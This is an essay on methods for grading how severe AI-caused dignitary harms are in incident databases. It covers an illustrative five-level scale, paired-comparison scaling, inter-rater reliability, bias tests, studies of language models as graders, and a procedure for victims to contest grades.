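Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content on Facebook. For each kind they saw, participants named a fine for the person who posted it and a sum that Facebook should spend on removing it immediately, with no upper limit on either. They also rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale. Americans rated images of child exploitation the worst, at an average of 4.68,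 and clickbait the mildest, at 2.48. The worst kind of content therefore scored less than twice as high as the mildest on this scale, but nearly fifteen times as high in the money answers.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a bounded scale hides how much worse the gravest harms are. That is probably right, although the two questions they compare measured different things, since a fine punishes the poster and the five-point question was about the participant's own feelings. The researchers also had to adjust the monetary answers heavily, capping the highest 5% and then rescaling each person's answers to a common range. Rescaling works when each person rates 33 kinds of content, but an editor who grades one incident a week doesn't have enough answers to rescale.

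A bounded scale is therefore the better choice, as long as nobody treats a 4 as twice as bad as a 2. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI incident data: exact severity scores are often arbitrary or inconsistent, so analysts should rely on the order of the levels.

The number of levels is partly a matter of convention. A three-level scale might put a tutor who loses two families as clients over a false accusation at the same level as a plumber who loses half his customers. Few graders could explain what separates a 6 from a 7 on a ten-level scale. Five levels is a reasonable start, with a bottom level for negligible harm and a top level that separates the most extreme cases from other grave ones. If a trial shows that graders can't reliably tell two neighbouring levels apart, the team should merge them.

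### An illustrative scale

The scale below is an untested illustration, and a team that adopts it will probably need to rewrite parts of it after a trial. It describes things a grader could find in an incident record, whereas the AI Incident Database's first scale relied on phrases such as "materially affected", which each grader has to interpret.

| Level | Standing | Treatment | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
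| 1 Negligible | Nobody treats the person differently | A mistake or rudeness that does not belittle the person | None, or brief annoyance |
| 2 Slight | A few people are wary for a short time, but no important relationship changes | Passing mockery or a mild insult | Upset for days, while ordinary life continues |
| 3 Moderate | Some people the person depends on avoid or distrust them, but most do not | A harsh insult, or a false accusation of a shameful crime | Upset for weeks, with lost sleep or avoidance of some people or places |
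| 4 Grave | Many people in one part of the person's life, such as work, think much less of them for months | A slur that treats the person as less than human; a sexual image that only its maker sees; a sexualised image without nudity that others see | Unable to work, study or socialise normally for months |
| 5 Extreme | Most people in nearly every part of the person's life shun or distrust them for a year or more | A realistic nude or sexual image that others see; any sexual image of a child | Unable to carry on most of ordinary life for a year or more, or a suicide attempt |

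Each column has a separate "Unknown" entry. The standing and distress columns cover the first year. A grader with only a month of evidence can give a provisional grade based on how long the harm will probably last.

The nurse whose colleagues pass round a fake nude image of her but support her is graded 5 for treatment and 1 for standing. Her distress grade is unknown until someone reports how she felt. The surgeon whom a hospital never calls because an AI summary confused the surgeon with someone else is graded 1 for both treatment and distress, but at least 3 for standing, because the surgeon might depend on the hospital for work.

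The treatment column contains the most debatable choices. It rates a sexual image as more severe if others see it than if only its maker does, which follows from the view that public degradation also attacks a person's place in society. Not everyone shares that view. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, asked 52 people to sort 20 kinds of content by severity and explain their choices. Forty were experts, mostly in content moderation, and the rest were ordinary social media users. They broadly agreed that harm was worse when it affected more people or a more vulnerable victim, but they disagreed about whether public or private harm was worse, even for the same kind of content.

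A few participants ranked sexual images posted without consent as less severe because the victim had chosen to share them with someone. One said he would blame himself. Such choices don't affect the grade, because they don't make the exposure less degrading, and the subject of a fake usually never shared a sexual image. Participants also switched between the viewpoint of the person targeted and that of someone who came across the content. Every column of the scale concerns the person in the image or text, so graders should not count their own revulsion.

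Level 5 for treatment still covers a wide range, from a fake nude that ten colleagues see to a fake sex video that millions see. If a large share of the incidents in a database are rated level 5, the editor should divide the level.

### Comparing cases in pairs

Two graders can still disagree about what "some people" or "a harsh insult" means. A reference case, which is a described case with a fixed severity level, gives them an example to compare with the incident they are grading. Sunstein and colleagues suggested a similar approach for punitive damages, in which jurors would rank the case before them among a set of example cases chosen in advance, without naming a sum of money.

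A committee could choose the reference cases by discussion, but its most forceful member might end up choosing them. Paired comparison gives everyone an equal say. Each grader privately reads two cases and answers one question, such as "Whose standing fell further?" Statisticians can then turn many such answers into positions on a line with the Bradley–Terry model. If case A has position a and case B has position b, the probability that a grader judges A to be worse is:

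P(A worse than B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Only the distance between the two positions matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds:

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose 75% of graders say that the plumber lost more standing than the tutor. The odds are 3 to 1, so the plumber's case is ln 3, or about 1.1 units, higher. If 75% also say that a coach whom a chatbot called a child abuser lost more standing than the plumber, the coach's case is another 1.1 units higher. That puts it 2.2 units above the tutor's, or odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that 90% of graders will say the coach lost more standing than the tutor. The team can check this by asking them. If only 60% say so, a single line doesn't describe the graders' judgements well, perhaps because they are thinking about different things in different pairs.

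The method works only if graders sometimes disagree. When every grader gives the same answer, the odds are infinite, and the pair shows which case is more severe but not by how much. Including cases of intermediate severity fixes this by linking the two through a chain of closer comparisons.

The distance between two cases measures how consistently graders judge one to be more severe than the other, not how much more harm it involves. If half the graders think a sexual fake is far more degrading than a racist label and the other half think the reverse, the model will place the two cases at the same point, although no grader thinks they are equal. A team should therefore calculate positions separately for different groups of graders before it treats two neighbouring cases as equally severe.

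### How other fields have ranked unlike harms

In 1977 the US government surveyed 60,000 adults about the seriousness of crimes. Each person was asked to treat the theft of a parked bicycle as a 10 and rate other crimes relative to it, so that a crime twice as serious would get a 20 (Bureau of Justice Statistics, *The Severity of Crime*, 1984). Each person rated 25 of the 204 crimes. The full report, *National Survey of Crime Severity* by Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues (1985), adds that the scale had no upper limit and that the researchers combined the answers with geometric means, a kind of average that a few very large answers cannot dominate.

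| Crime | Score |
|---|---|
| A bomb in a public building kills 20 people | 72.1 |
| A police officer knowingly makes a false arrest | 9.6 |
| An employer refuses to hire someone because of race | 6.4 |
| A man runs his hands over a woman's body and runs away | 5.1 |
| A man exposes himself in public | 4.7 |
| A thief picks a pocket of $100 | 4.4 |
| Someone makes an obscene phone call | 1.9 |
| A child under 16 plays truant | 0.2 |

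These scores show that ordinary people can place humiliation and theft on one scale, but not that the public of 1977 was right to rank a sexual assault only slightly above a stolen $100. Attitudes to such conduct have probably changed since then and may change again, so a team should repeat its own comparisons every few years.

Participants were also judging more than harm. An attempted killing in which the gun misfired and the victim escaped unhurt scored 16.4, while a stabbing that needed no medical treatment scored 11.8. The attempted killing caused less physical injury, so its higher score presumably reflects the attacker's intent. Blame is likely to influence graders in the same way if they are asked which AI incident is "more serious".

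Another pair of scores is in the wrong order. A bomb that slightly injured one person scored 33.0, but one that slightly injured twenty scored 30.5. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests that this may have happened because nobody rated all 204 crimes, so people who saw one version may not have seen the other. Asking people to compare the two versions directly would almost certainly have corrected the order.

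The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that groups generally agreed, with some differences. Crime victims gave higher scores than other people, and white participants gave higher scores than participants from other racial groups. Older people took large thefts more seriously. Men and women did not differ significantly in their overall pattern of scores.

Health researchers have used paired comparison on a similar scale. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, using a "disability weight" for every condition that ranges from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death). According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the first large set of weights came from a panel of ten health experts, and critics objected to relying on so few people.

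For the 2010 revision, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, turned to the general public, surveying 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Participants read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. The researchers estimated positions for 220 conditions by fitting a probit model to about 380,000 answers. This model works much like Bradley–Terry but uses a different curve to turn distances into probabilities. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or above with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

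Part of this agreement may come from what the question asked. Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health rather than welfare, because an illness's effect on welfare depends on things like insurance and family support, which vary between societies. Graders may likewise agree more when they compare only standing, or only treatment, than when they compare whole incidents.

The wording of a description can greatly change how severe people judge the same condition to be. After criticism of the 2010 descriptions, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) revised 30 of them and collected answers from another 30,660 people in four European countries. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 once the description mentioned social isolation, and the weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from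 0.047 to 0.296 once the description mentioned incontinence. A reference case that mentions a victim's tears could likewise rank above an equally distressing case that doesn't.

Two sets of severity weights can also correlate strongly and still differ widely on some conditions. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with 37,318 people in Japan. The Japanese weights correlated highly with the international ones, yet 55 of 226 conditions (24%) differed by more than a factor of two. The Japanese weights tended to be higher for injuries and for loss of hearing or sight, and lower for mental and substance use disorders. When participants saw the same pair twice, 21.6% of them changed their answer, so even a careful person's choice is weak evidence about which of two similarly severe conditions is worse.

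Countries agreed less about online content. Jiang and colleagues found that no two of their eight countries ranked the 66 kinds of content in the same order, and correlations between countries ranged from about 0.63 to 0.89. Intimate images posted without consent ranked relatively high in Egypt and relatively low in Brazil and the United States, while harassment ranked relatively high in Turkey and low in Egypt. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each kind of content received only about 100 ratings per country, but they are a reason not to choose reference cases with graders from one country and use them everywhere.

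The countries agreed most about the mildest and the most severe content and least about the content in between. This is partly arithmetic, since content can reach the top of a combined ranking only if most countries rate it highly. Still, graders will probably need the most help in the middle of a scale, so a team should put extra reference cases there.

### Building the set

A team could begin with thirty short cases for each component. Thirty cases make 435 possible pairs, which is too many for most graders to judge, so each grader judges a random selection. If twenty graders judge 60 pairs each, the team gets 1,200 judgements, and each case appears in about 80 of them.

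Every description should cover the same facts in the same order. For harm to someone's standing, these could be what the output said, who saw it, whether they believed it, how long this lasted and how they then behaved. The description shouldn't include a famous name or the sum a court awarded, since either could influence the comparison.

The choice of graders also affects the result. For health, Salomon and colleagues note that professionals know many conditions, patients know their own condition best, and the public has a democratic claim to be heard when the weights guide public policy. Patients may also adapt to a condition and so understate the loss. For dignitary harm, the graders should include people who have been the subject of sexual fakes or false accusations, because others may not know what these experiences are like. They shouldn't be the only graders, since few of them will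 have experienced both.

The positions show the order of the cases but not where one level ends and the next begins. Health researchers faced the same problem when turning positions into weights between 0 and 1. They asked people to compare a programme that saved 1,000 lives with one that spared a larger number of people a lifelong illness. In Japan, these answers hardly varied with the severity of the illness, so Nomura and colleagues had to use the answers from 2010 instead. In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) avoided such questions in one of their models by including "full health" and "being dead" among the cases that people compared.

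A team can adapt the Korean approach by including a plainly harmless case and one of the worst cases it can imagine. The team then asks a separate group to match a sample of cases to the written levels, and draws each boundary where the group's choices change from one level to the next. The best reference cases lie near the middle of a level, because uncertainty about the level of a case near a boundary would carry over to every case that a grader compares with it.

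If one group of graders rates a case at level 2 and another rates it at level 4, it is a poor reference case. The team should publish it in a list of contested cases, because dropping it without saying so would make the scale look more widely accepted than it is.

The following set shows what the result might look like. I­t is invented, and no graders have compared these cases.

| Level | Standing | Treatment | Distress |
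|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chatbot tells a journalist that a radio host stole money; the journalist checks and finds it false | An automatic camera keeps following a referee's bald head | A man is annoyed by an invented parking fine and forgets it the next day |
| 2 | A chatbot says a baker broke hygiene rules; a few customers ask about it and accept her denial | A photo app captions a student's portrait "scruffy" | A singer broods over an insult for three days but performs as usual |
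| 3 | A chatbot says a tutor was sacked for theft; two of his twelve families leave | A chatbot writes a cruel poem about a teacher's stammer | A teacher sleeps badly for six weeks and avoids the staff room |
| 4 | A chatbot calls a plumber a fraud; half his customers stay away for six months | A photo program labels a black man's portrait with the name of an ape | A student is too upset to attend classes for four months |
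| 5 | A chatbot calls a coach a child abuser; a year later most of the town believes it | A fake nude image of a nurse circulates among her colleagues | A woman stops working and sees almost nobody for a year |

A grader picks the most likely of the written levels, then compares the new case with the reference cases at that level and the levels on either side. For example, if an electrician lost a third of his customers for two months, the grader compares his loss of standing with the tutor's and the plumber's. If it was greater than the tutor's but less than the plumber's, the grade is 3 or 4. The grader chooses the grade of the closer reference case and records the other as a possibility.

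### Using court awards as evidence of order

Court awards cannot set the levels, because one sum can reflect very different amounts of harm. Suppose a team set level 4 at compensation above £40,000 and level 5 at compensation above £100,000. Blake and Seymour, who each received £45,000 over tweets that Laurence Fox deleted within a day, would be at level 4. Kai Spears, who received $1.75 million in compensation, would be far above the threshold for level 5, largely because an American jury set the sum. Louis Dey's grade could have fallen because the South African court was lenient with the schoolboys who had mocked him, although he had suffered no less.

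Converting damages awards into severity grades is not much safer within one country. An English libel award is a single sum, so nobody can recover separate grades for standing and distress from it. The formula that Sunstein and colleagues proposed converts the other way, from jurors' ratings to dollars, and the result is an amount of punishment rather than a measure of harm.

The order of two awards can still be informative. If two British employment tribunals award £8,000 and £35,000 for injury to feelings in the same year, the second worker probably suffered more distress. A team can treat this as one more paired comparison, in which the tribunals have "voted" for the second case, and ignore the size of the gap. The comparison is fair only under certain conditions:

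- both awards come from the same legal system and the same kind of claim
- both compensate for the component that the team is grading
- the team has removed punitive damages and lost earnings, and has adjusted for inflation and rising ceilings
- no cap or fixed sum determined either award
- the gap is too large to be an ordinary difference between two judges

Awards of £12,000 and £13,000 would fail the last condition, even though they are in different bands. The £8,000 and £35,000 awards would also count only towards distress, since injury to feelings is weak evidence of what colleagues thought of the worker.

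A comparison of two tribunal awards should count for no more than one grader's judgement. The tribunals heard evidence that graders haven't seen, but they may have undervalued the distress of some kinds of victim. If graders consistently rank the two cases in the opposite order to the awards, the team should reread both decisions. The case description may have left out something the tribunal thought important, or the higher award may have reflected the employer's behaviour at the hearing.

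### Grading an output that has harmed nobody

An evaluator who tests a model before release has outputs but no victim. Treatment is still fairly easy to grade because it depends mainly on the output's content. Standing depends on readers, so the evaluator has to assume an audience and should write that assumption down before looking at any outputs.

A workable default is to assume that the output concerns an identifiable private person with an ordinary reputation, and that it reaches twenty people who know that person or are about to deal with them. The evaluator can also assume that these readers have no independent reason to doubt the output and see no correction for a year. If the output itself expresses doubt, the evaluator can allow for that, but a general warning that the model makes mistakes should count for little.

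The size of the assumed audience affects how well the grades separate the outputs. Suppose a model makes three false statements about a sports coach whose club has twenty families.

| False statement | One parent reads it | All twenty families read it |
|---|---|---|
| He once got a parking fine | 1 | 1 |
| He lost his last job for drinking at work | 3 | 4 |
| He abused children | 3 | 5 |

With one parent as the audience, both of the last two statements get a 3 for standing, because either might lead that parent to remove a child from the club. Equal scores may be realistic for one private conversation with a chatbot, but they don't help a developer decide which failure to fix first. The two statements get different scores when the evaluator assumes the larger audience. Those scores describe what a statement could do if it spread, and the evaluator should label them that way.

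Which of two outputs is more severe can depend on who reads them. If one output falsely says that an accountant invented her qualifications and another says that she is having an affair, the first would probably harm her more with employers and the second more with her family. The evaluator should therefore grade a sample of outputs for a second audience as well, and report both grades for any outputs whose order changes.

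Scoring a sexual image also requires an assumption about who will see it. On the illustrative scale, a realistic nude of a real adult is a 4 for treatment if only the user who requested it sees it, and a 5 if that user shows it to others. Since a developer can't control what the user does with the image, it is sensible to assume that others will see it. The evaluator should record separately how often the model produces such images and how often users share them.

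Distress is the hardest component to grade without a victim. The evaluator can imagine how an ordinary person would react to learning of the output and compare that reaction with the reference cases. But people are poor at predicting how long a loss will hurt, so it is often better to leave the distress grade blank.

Evaluators should mark all these grades as assumed. If an output later harms a real person, the editor of an incident database should grade that case again using evidence from the case itself, because the real audience may have been one sceptical friend or an entire town.

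## Testing whether graders agree and whether they are biased

A team that has written a scale should try it out before publishing any grades. At least two people grade the same incidents without seeing each other's answers, and the team calculates how far they agree. The usual measure for ordered levels is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), where w_ij = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

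O_ij is the share of incidents that the first grader put at level i and the second at level j. E_ij is the share we would expect if their choices were unrelated, calculated by multiplying the first grader's share of i grades by the second's share of j grades. The scale has k levels. The weight w_ij is zero when the graders agree and grows with the square of the gap, so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. Since (k − 1)² cancels out, kappa compares the graders' average squared gap with the average expected by chance.

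Suppose two graders rate the loss of standing in ten invented incidents on the five-level scale.

| Incident | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grader | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Second grader | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Squared gap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The squared gaps add up to 7, an average of 0.7. To find the chance figure, we pair each of the first grader's ten grades with each of the second's. Those 100 pairings have an average squared gap of 3.5, so kappa is 1 − 0.7/3.5 = 0.8. The graders gave the same level to only six incidents, but most of their disagreements were small. The disagreement on incident J lowers kappa the most. If the second grader had given it a 5, kappa would be 0.92.

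### When nearly everything is negligible

Kappa can also be low when graders hardly ever disagree. Suppose they rate 100 incidents and use only two of the levels.

| | Second grader: 1 | Second grader: 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: 1 | 95 | 2 |
| First grader: 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two graders agree on 96 incidents. The average squared gap between their scores is 0.16, but chance alone would produce only about 0.23, because two people who nearly always answer "1" will usually match. Kappa is therefore about 0.31.

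This points to a real problem, even though it looks unfair to the graders. At least one grader rated each of five incidents moderately harmful, but both gave only one of the five that rating. Anyone using the database to find harmful incidents would get very different lists depending on which grader's ratings they used.

The two reviewers in the MIT pilot also scored 0.31 on severity. Most incidents do no harm of most types, so a large share of "negligible" ratings may have lowered their score. A team should publish the full table of paired grades alongside kappa so readers can see where graders disagreed. It should also choose trial incidents from every severity level, and report separately how often graders disagreed about whether the evidence supported any grade.

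### How many graders are enough

Averaging several people's grades cancels out some of their individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of n graders from the reliability r of one:

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If one grader's reliability is 0.31, the average of five graders has a reliability of about 0.69. Reaching 0.8, a common target, takes about nine graders.

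The prediction assumes that the graders are equally reliable, judge the same thing, and make independent errors. Using kappa as r also treats kappa as an estimate of one grader's reliability. Averaging assumes equal steps between levels, so the median is safer for a published grade, though the formula is only a rough guide for medians.

The starting figure of 0.31 is also uncertain. If the true reliability were 0.45, five graders would be enough to reach 0.8, but if it were 0.2, the team would need sixteen. Nine graders for every incident would be too expensive for most databases. It makes more sense to use large panels for the reference cases and incidents near an important threshold, and one or two graders for the rest.

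### Changing only the victim

Graders can agree perfectly and still share a bias. To test for this, a team can make two versions of an incident record that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the grade.

| Detail to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|
| Victim's gender or race | What the output said, who saw it and how they reacted |
| Victim's fame | Size of the audience, whether it believed the output, and the consequences |
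| Victim's country | Language of the record, how readers reacted and how the victim felt |
| Sum the victim claims | The fact that the victim is suing |
| Order of the cases | The cases themselves |

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of how language models prioritise emergency patients, tests for bias by changing the patient's gender and first name while keeping the symptoms and medical history the same. It leaves out 22 cases, such as pregnancy complications, where changing the gender would make no medical sense. It also swaps names that suggest the same race and gender, such as Keisha and Aaliyah. If this changes the grades as much as changing the race does, the graders may be reacting to particular names.

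Another audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), states the patient's race and sex in some versions and suggests them only through a name in others. A severity test should do both, because a grader who is careful when a record describes "a Black woman" may be less careful when it gives only the name "Aisha".

Some incidents don't belong in the test because the swap changes the harm. For example, a photo program labelled a black man's portrait with the name of an ape, and changing his race would change the harm. Moving an incident to another country can also change how degrading an image is by local standards. Before it sees any results, the team should decide which grades ought to stay the same after a swap.

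The criterion for failure should also be set in advance. One reasonable limit is an average shift of 0.1 levels, the result of one victim in ten moving up a level because of their name. The grader fails if the whole 95% confidence interval for the shift lies beyond that limit, and passes if the whole interval lies within it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8 levels, 400 pairs give a margin of error of about ±0.08 levels. A shift of 0.25 would be a clear failure, while a shift of 0.05 would be inconclusive. With 40 pairs the margin is about ±0.25, so only large biases would be detectable. Human graders should each see just one version of a record, or they will guess the purpose of the test, but showing them only one version makes the comparison even less precise.

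The team should check combinations of race and gender, such as black men and black women, separately, because Gilboa and Kricheli-Katz found lower awards for black men but not for black women.

### Adding a sum and changing the order

To test for anchoring, the team could write four versions of a record about a plumber whom a chatbot called a fraud. The first would not mention a lawsuit, the second would mention one without a sum, and the third and fourth would state that he is suing for $50,000 and $50 million. The team needs the second version because suing may be real evidence of distress. If grades rise only when the sum appears or gets larger, graders are probably anchoring on it.

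*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether a language model's score depends on an earlier one. Some prompts tell the model that it is grading a revised answer, and others also give it a random earlier score. An editor reviewing an old grade in a database faces the same problem, and should record a new grade before looking at the old one.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that anchoring affects most language models, though it was mildest in models that reason before they answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that models with low confidence are more easily swayed, even when their original answers are accurate. The test should therefore include incidents with little documentation, such as a single news report, which probably leave a grader least certain.

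For the order test, half the graders could see an invented parking fine and then a false accusation of theft, while the other half see an invented child abuse conviction and then the same accusation. Both groups should give the theft accusation the same grade. Comparing it with the fixed reference cases should reduce any effect of order, because every grader then has the same mild and grave examples in mind.

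### Language models as graders

Language models can grade far more incidents than people can, and some recent evidence suggests that their average ratings can be close to people's. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate how toxic or how positive sentences were and compared the ratings with averages from ten to fifteen people. Across 240 combinations of task, model, prompt and scale, the models' average ratings were typically within 0.11 points of the human average on a seven-point scale.

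The results were worse for toxicity, which is closer to humiliation. In 83% of the toxicity combinations, the model missed the human average for individual sentences by more than half a point. Switching to a scale from −3 to 3 made models overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral". Longer instructions with examples helped, and the choice of model mattered more than any other part of the design.

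Giving a model an example can also change how it grades other cases. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a grader for a financial advice system whose scores for unrelated answers shifted after its developers added one example of a 4-point answer. Database maintainers who give a model a new reference case should therefore check whether it still grades earlier cases the same way.

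Models may also use only part of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided extreme ratings. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, renumbered a five-point scale for rating summaries and found that the numbering affected agreement with human ratings. One small Llama model's correlation with those ratings was 0.34 on a scale of 1 to 5, 0.26 on 2 to 6, and 0.45 on 3 to 7. The models in that study were much smaller than the best current ones, but it is easy to test a model by giving it some incidents that people have firmly placed at levels 1 and 5 and seeing whether it uses those levels.

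Another basic test of consistency is to run a grader several times on the same case. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three models gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on one benchmark. The best model in the MIT pilot did much better, at 94%.

Averaging repeated runs of one model can make its scores look very reliable, but this reliability measures only how consistent the scores are across runs. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The reliability was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the five-run average, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Five runs of one model are not equivalent to five human graders, because the runs share the model's tendencies.

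*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how much graders can differ in leniency. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese essays, each out of 1,000 points, and had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet the most lenient model scored the essays 30 points above the human graders on average, while the strictest scored them 189 points below. Correlation doesn't measure this gap, because a grader who takes 200 points off every essay still puts them in the same order. Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove the gap.

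Updates can also change how strictly a model grades. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. Switching models could therefore distort trends in an incident database, just as changing editors can.

Sunkavalli also tested correcting each model's scores with 100 essays that people had already graded. This removed most of the average difference between versions, and regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes. The correction was less useful near a pass mark. Judged by the human scores, one very strict model wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed another 16%. A regulator shouldn't let a model with error rates like these decide alone whether an incident crosses a reporting threshold.

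When a model gives several scores in one answer, a general impression can influence all of them. In the same study, asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved this effect in six cheaper models. This result is useful for databases that grade standing, treatment and distress separately.

A model's ratings can also depend on the victim's group. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments on ten questions, including whether a comment was humiliating. Even after they adjusted for how hateful human raters had found each comment and how strict each model was overall, all nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than expected. The comments about each group were different, and the human ratings may themselves be biased, so this is weaker evidence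 than an identity swap, but it does show which swaps to try.

### Models that estimate damages

General-purpose language models predicted court awards poorly in one study, which is a reason for incident databases not to use such predictions as a measure of severity. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what the European Court of Human Rights awards for suffering, humiliation and similar harm. Always guessing the median of earlier awards missed the true figure by about €11,000 on average. Of sixteen set-ups in which a general-purpose language model read the facts of each case, only one beat that guess, by about €200. GPT-5.4 missed by about €25,400 when asked directly and €16,300 when told to reason through the case first.

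Some errors came from adding up the harm to each victim. In a case with 195 applicants, one model predicted €1.5 million, but the court had awarded €7,500 in total.

Two of the set-ups did much better when the researchers added the sums the applicants had claimed and the court's reasoning about compensation. One model's average error fell from about €18,200 to €8,800. Pu and colleagues warn that claimed sums can act as anchors. But the court's reasoning often reveals that it awarded nothing, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the claims. A model that can estimate the award only when given the claim isn't measuring the harm independently.

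### When all the graders share an error

Suppose pupils pass round a fake nude of a male teacher, and five editors all give it a 2 for treatment because they believe that sexual images can't really degrade men. On the illustrative scale, all five are wrong by three levels. Adding more editors who share this belief would not help, because the improvement predicted by the Spearman–Brown formula depends on the editors' errors being independent.

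Sachdeva and Boudol found that their nine models agreed well about whether comments called for violence, but the five possible answers to that question didn't work as five steps of increasing hatefulness. The researchers who analyzed the original human ratings had similar problems and merged some of the levels. A team can find such problems by checking whether incidents at each level are worse than those one level below.

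A grader who gives every incident a 3 will also pass every identity-swap and anchoring test. The team therefore needs pairs of records that should get different grades. If the coach's neighbours believed an accusation of child abuse in one version and laughed at it in the other, his standing grade should be much lower in the second. If it isn't, the grader is probably rating the accusation and ignoring its effect.

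The best check on validity is to compare the grades with evidence the graders haven't seen. A team could grade some incidents from early news reports, wait for court testimony about who avoided the victim, and ask a separate group to grade standing from that testimony. This won't work for every incident, but even twenty cases could reveal a consistent error.

### Whether to publish one grade

Graders can disagree without any of them being wrong. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated prompts that could lead a chatbot to harm disabled people. They ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. They also disagreed about whether the chatbot's answer was harmful in 143 of 525 cases. A fifth person settled these disputes and judged 57 of the answers harmful, which raised the overall share of harmful answers from 17.5% to 23.6%. That share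 could therefore change depending on how one person judges pity or erasure.

People outside a targeted group can rate harm lower or higher than its members do, depending on the group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from both. Outsiders gave lower ratings to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about black people, women and LGBTQ+ people.

The question graders are asked also affects how much ratings differ between groups. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated the harmfulness of AI-generated images from 0 to 4. When asked about harm to themselves, Black participants gave an average rating of 1.2 and white participants 0.77. When asked about harm to other people, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, a gap less than half as large. The smaller gap is another reason for graders to set aside their own reactions.

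One reason to show disagreement among graders is that an average can hide it. If half the graders give an image a 1 for treatment and half give it a 5, the average is 3, a grade nobody chose. Readers would think the image is moderately degrading, when the graders disagree about whether it is degrading at all. When a minority of graders disagrees with the rest, they may also be the people who know most about the insult.

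But a database is hard to use if it doesn't give each incident a single grade. A regulator can't apply a threshold to a spread of opinions, and a company could quote the lowest grade. Victims may also want a clear statement that what happened to them was serious. If only a few graders belong to each group, their average may reflect their personalities more than any shared view.

How to handle disagreement depends on which component the graders disagree about. Whether a plumber's customers believed he was a fraud is a question of fact, so graders should discuss the evidence and look for more. How degrading a slur is depends partly on values, and discussion may only lead graders in the minority to keep quiet. For the treatment component, the database should therefore publish the median, show how many graders chose each level, and mark the grade as contested if the grades cluster around different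 levels. It can then filter incidents by the median while still showing the disagreement.

Simulated panels are a poor substitute for recruiting people from different groups. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked three models to predict how incriminating human mock jurors would find a confession, on a scale from 0 to 10, based on each juror's sex, ethnicity, income, education and politics. The predictions were off by 2.5 to 3.4 points on average, while the jurors' own ratings differed from their group's average by about 2. Some models were less accurate for poorer, less educated or ethnic minority jurors, whose views a panel is most likely to lack. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a team would still need ratings from real people to check.

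### How a victim can contest a grade

The person an incident concerns often knows things that no reporter wrote down. A database should let them, or someone they choose, challenge a grade without hiring a lawyer. To do that, they first need to see the grade and the evidence and reasoning behind it. Mylius reports that one can usually understand what went wrong from the MIT tracker's stored justifications.

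A workable procedure has four steps.

1. The victim says what is wrong or missing, and can send evidence in confidence.
2. An editor checks the new evidence and removes any claimed sum from what the graders will see.
3. Two graders who haven't seen the old grade regrade the incident separately, and a third joins them if they differ by more than one level.
4. The editor replies within a fixed time, such as 30 days, explains the result and records any change like any other revision.

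Victims shouldn't have to prove their distress to a stranger. Someone who doesn't want to describe it can ask the database's editor to leave that grade as "unknown", and this shouldn't affect the other two grades. The editor can state in the public record that confidential evidence supported a change without revealing what it was. Readers then have to trust the editor, so an outside reviewer should check some of these decisions.

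The company behind the system should be able to correct facts too. For example, it might have logs showing that only one person saw a false accusation. Its evidence should go through the same steps, and the victim should have a chance to respond to it.

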